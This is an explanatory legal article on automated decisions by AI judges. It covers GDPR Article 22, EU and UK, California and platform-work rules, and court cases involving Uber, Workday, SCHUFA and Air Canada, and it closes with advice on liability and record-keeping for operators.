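Some automatic decisions are unlawful however accurate the judge is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. An operator that follows this rule may still be liable for harm its judge causes.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so an operator needs an exception even if nobody objects.

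In December 2023, the Court ruled on what counts as an automated decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

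Under this ruling, a vendor whose AI judge returns a score, such as 0.94, and lets customers set the threshold may still count in law as making the decision if those customers almost always act on the score.

Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must consider the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the result. When drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands over deactivations for alleged fraud, the company said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority added in a March 2025 draft that reviewers must also use their authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication. Records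 of review times and of how reviewers handled planted cases could therefore help an operator in court.

A human review after a decision takes effect can satisfy the safeguards in Article 22, but the original decision was still made without a human. If a suspension takes effect at 2 a.m. and someone reviews it at 9 a.m., the suspended worker has already lost seven hours of work because of a decision that software made alone.

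A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract or refuses a benefit. Under the GDPR's preamble, significant decisions include automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. Blocking one chatbot answer is almost certainly not significant. Suspending a marketplace account may or may not be, depending on whether the seller lives on the income.

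Article 22 allows significant automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. Saving money is not enough to make automation necessary. A lender that answers thousands of applications an hour has a better case for necessity than a marketplace that suspends three sellers a day and could have an employee review each suspension. Consent is a weak basis when the person depends on the other party for work, as drivers do, because few could refuse. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

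An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court ruled on what this requires, after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used personal data to reach that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

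The Court also suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An operator could do this even with a decision model that gives no reasons. It would run the suspended seller's record again with her invoices attached, and tell her if the score fell, say from 0.94 to 0.30. Before telling her, it should repeat the test with slightly reworded criteria, because if the rewording flips the verdict, the change in score doesn't explain much.

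### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had deactivated drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A French human rights organization took the complaints to CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

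The regulator applied Article 22 on the ground that no human took part in the decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes part of this, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

| Ground for deactivation | What the regulator found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Software suspended accounts temporarily | These suspensions were usually brief, and no such account was closed permanently without human review |
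| Low customer ratings | Software suspended accounts temporarily and, if the low ratings persisted, permanently | It never automated permanent deactivations |

The two sides therefore disagree about the facts only on permanent deactivations. Even if a court accepted Uber's account of those, it would still have to decide whether a temporary suspension affects a driver significantly. The regulator says it does, because drivers lose their income from Uber while suspended. A court might see an hour's suspension differently from a week's.

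Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. It also weakens any argument that Uber needed software to decide these cases, since 126 a year is about one every three days. At €500 per review, the rate used for the tablet factory, reviewing all 126 would have cost €63,000.

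The authority did not have to show that the deactivations were wrong, since a system that flagged only guilty drivers would have broken the same rule. It also found that Uber had broken a separate GDPR requirement by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both practices.

PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board had recorded no final court decision as of 8 October. The company is also fighting Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million that came from the same French complaint. PPC Land cites an analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or faced a challenge, so the amount could still change. Drivers may also seek money, since PersonalData.io, a Swiss group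 that helped them obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action.

### Whether the EU will loosen the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. PPC Land reports that it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. It would also state that an operator may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. The argument that someone could easily have looked at 126 cases would then be much weaker, though Uber would still have had to meet one of the conditions.

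The member states, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, appear to have rejected this change. An early Council draft removed it, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org, and *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

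Two summaries of the Council's position, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), list its changes to the GDPR, including a longer deadline for reporting data breaches and a definition of scientific research. Neither lists a change to Article 22. This suggests that the Council still wants to leave Article 22 unchanged, although the summaries may omit changes in the full mandate. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new text.

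### The same suspension under five sets of rules

Suppose that an AI judge suspects a courier of faking deliveries, and the platform wants the verdict to suspend her account at once.

| Rules | May the judge suspend her alone? | What she can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| UK data protection law | Generally yes, with safeguards | Much the same | In force |
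| EU Platform Work Directive | No | Written reasons and a review | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if people can oversee the system | An explanation of the AI's role | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Yes, if she can opt out or appeal to a person | Notice, and information about the logic | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

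The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets operators make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they inform the people affected, let them respond, arrange human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The stricter rules survive mainly for sensitive data. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has long advised that rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement. A British platform can therefore suspend a user automatically and offer human intervention afterwards, whereas a platform in the EU needs an exception before it can do so.

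The Platform Work Directive is stricter than either. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform, and neither a contract nor consent changes that. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. A dispute about whether a brief suspension is significant would hardly matter under these rules. But a platform needs staff on call at night, because a courier who is committing fraud can keep working until someone examines the case.

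The AI Act regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, firing, credit and public benefits. The Act requires a person to confirm each verdict only for some biometric identification. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a significant decision that they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person made the final decision, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover.

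These duties will apply later than planned. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The dates were moved because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Digital Policy Alert records that the change became law in July 2026. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

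California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including decisions about work. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The state also adopted a law on firing decisions in September 2026. A company that operates in both California and the EU can't copy its compliance process from one to the other, because an appeal to a person may be enough in California where the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person from the start.

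### A halted batch has no rights

These rules concern decisions about people, and a humidity reading or a photograph of a chipped tablet isn't information about a person. The factory can therefore let its judge hold batches of tablets without an exception under Article 22, and nobody has a right to an explanation. Its restrictions come from the rules on making medicines, including the proposed Annex 22.

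EU medicines law requires a "qualified person", a named expert whom the manufacturer must employ or retain, to certify each batch before it goes on sale. The AI judge may stop a batch alone, but its pass can't replace that certification. This arrangement suits the factory because wrongly passing a batch costs it far more than wrongly stopping one.

A verdict on a batch can become a decision about a person if the factory links the two. If software automatically cut the pay of the press operator whose batches the judge held most often, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to the pay cut. Whether the GDPR applies also depends on the affected party's legal form. A self-employed watch seller can invoke it, but a limited company generally can't and would have to rely on its contract or on the complaint rules of the Digital Services Act.

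### Who answers for the verdict

An AI judge often involves at least four parties, and each controls a different part of the result.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The underlying model and its updates |
| Vendor | The product built on the model, its default criteria and the advice on how to use it |
| Deployer | The evidence supplied, the threshold, the action and the review |
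| Reviewer | Whether to confirm or reverse a particular verdict |

The deployer is usually the easiest to hold liable, because it dealt with the person who suffered the harm. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot wasn't acting as a judge, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but an operator would still have little hope of persuading a court that its AI judge, and not the company, was responsible for suspending an account.

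A lawsuit against Workday, a US company whose platform many employers use for hiring, is testing a defense vendors have often used, that they only supply software. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, and he concluded that no person had read his application. He sued in February 2023. Workday replied that it doesn't make hiring decisions.

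In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination law can apply to an agent when an employer delegates part of its hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates. Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. An AI judge that weighs a whole application against a rubric seems closer to the second kind.

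In a further order on 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates its screening tools from its headquarters there, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by the US law firm Duane Morris. Many of the plaintiffs live outside California and applied for jobs elsewhere, according to the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If Lin's reasoning holds, a vendor could face its home state's law over rejections across the country.

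The judge also let one plaintiff's disability claim proceed. The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools rely on indirect signs such as gaps in employment, which can disadvantage people who have been ill even if the software never receives a diagnosis. The judge dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it. These rulings don't decide whether Workday discriminated. The company denies it and told reporters that its technology evaluates only job qualifications, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

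The central claim is disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient reason, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose an AI judge passes 55% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. An employer could still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary. An employer with a few dozen applicants may have too few for the ratio to be reliable. The vendor sees applications to many employers, so it is often better able to detect the problem.

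Model providers are further from the decision, and no ruling described here makes one liable for a verdict. The provider of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer uses it to screen applicants. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. A company can put a language model to such a use by writing one new paragraph of criteria.

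A deployer that has paid for the harm may try to recover the money from its vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The tablet factory makes about 36,500 batches a year. At the rates Li and colleagues calculated, judging them all would cost $1.61 with JEV and less than $450 even with GPT-6 Astra. A cap at that level would not cover a single wrong stop costing €20,000. A deployer that depends on a cheap judge should negotiate a separate cap, buy insurance or carry the risk itself.

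### Money paid out by mistake

Wrong passes raise the opposite question, whether an operator can recover its losses from the people who got something past its checks. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued the investment firm Solo Capital and many other defendants in London to recover about £1.4 billion, alleging that they had obtained dividend tax refunds they weren't entitled to. SKAT had paid the refunds through a largely automated process.

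The High Court dismissed the claim in October 2025, and the judge described SKAT's controls on refund claims as almost nonexistent. SKAT has permission to appeal. The case did not involve an AI judge, and the outcome also depended on the details of the refund claims, so it sets no general rule for automated systems. But it suggests that organisations using such systems could struggle to sue for deceit. In English law, a claimant suing for deceit must normally show that a false statement misled them, which is harder if no person read the statement and the process would have paid anyway.

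An operator can reduce this risk by making its checks depend on what applicants declare and recording that dependence in the log. For example, the software might compare a declared shareholding with a bank's confirmation and log that it would have refused payment without a match. The operator could then at least show what a false declaration caused, whereas a log entry reading only "approved" would be much weaker evidence.

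### Blame for the reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of a system the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her 2019 paper examines the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although the automation had also shaped what the operators knew and could do.

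A reviewer of AI verdicts can easily be blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. Suppose a platform gives her thirty seconds to review each account suspension, shows her the verdict before the evidence, and requires a manager's signature whenever she disagrees. If she confirms a wrongful suspension, the log will show that she confirmed it, but not necessarily that she had no time to examine the evidence. Her employer usually has to pay the compensation, but she can lose her job, and a professional such as the qualified person in a drug factory can be sanctioned personally.

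Reviewers should still answer for their decisions to the extent that they could know the relevant facts and change the outcome. An inspector who had the test results, an hour to read them and full authority to keep a batch on hold can fairly take responsibility for releasing it. The Platform Work Directive addresses part of the problem by protecting people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including for overriding a decision. But it can't protect a reviewer who confirms a bad verdict because her employer gave her too little time, unless someone can later prove how much time she had.

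### What product liability covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. This liability also covers defects that arise in software after the sale, for example through an update or what a system learns in use, as long as the software is still under the manufacturer's control.

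The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only people can claim, not companies, and financial loss alone doesn't qualify. It therefore does far more for the victims of some errors than of others:

| Error by an AI judge | Result under the directive |
|---|---|
| It passes a faulty batch, and a patient falls ill | The patient can claim from the drug maker |
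| It wrongly stops a batch, and the factory destroys it | No claim, because the loss is a company's |
| It wrongly suspends a seller, who loses a month's income | No claim, because the loss is only financial |

The patient doesn't have to prove that an AI judge made the mistake, because the defective product is the tablet. The drug maker would then have to claim against the judge's vendor under their contract, subject to its liability cap. The suspended seller needs a different legal basis. If the suspension broke the GDPR, she can seek compensation under it for financial loss and distress. Otherwise, she depends on her contract and national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

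The new directive may affect operators most through its rules on evidence. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has about the product, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect where the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A company that keeps poor records can therefore lose a case it might otherwise have won.

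### Records that can reconstruct a verdict

A log of verdicts and overrides helps the next reviewer, but it is not enough to settle a dispute over liability, because the parties will disagree about which of them caused the error.

| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including images and attachments | Did the judge have the evidence it needed? |
| Model version, settings and the exact criteria | Which judge decided, and who had last changed it? |
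| Raw output, confidence, threshold and resulting action | Did the verdict fail, or the software that carried it out? |
| The tests behind the threshold, and who approved it | Did the deployer have good reason to rely on the judge? |
| The notice to the affected person, with the time it was sent | Could she contest the decision, and when? |
| What the reviewer saw, in what order and for how long | Did a person really decide? |
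| Appeals, later test results and other outcomes | Was the verdict wrong? |
| Rates of stops and reversals by group, where the law allows | Did the judge disadvantage some people? |
| Contracts and suppliers' notices of changes | Who had agreed to bear this risk? |

The operator has to save the output because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a dispute begins. An explanation generated after a complaint is a new text, possibly from a different model. It isn't evidence of why the original judge reached its verdict, and the operator should label it in the file as a later explanation.

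Disputes can outlast the periods for which the law requires records to be kept. Deployers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. In the Uber case, the first incidents occurred in 2018, the French complaint followed in 2020 and the fine came in 2026. More than three years after Mobley filed his lawsuit, the court was still deciding which claims could proceed.

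Keeping everything forever isn't lawful either, because the GDPR limits how long a company may store personal data. An operator can base the storage period on the time limit for legal claims, restrict access during that period, and suspend deletion for any case in dispute. It can keep test results, criteria and version histories much longer, as these usually contain little personal data. Someone outside the team that runs the judge should control the log, since courts will give little weight to a record that the team can edit after a complaint.
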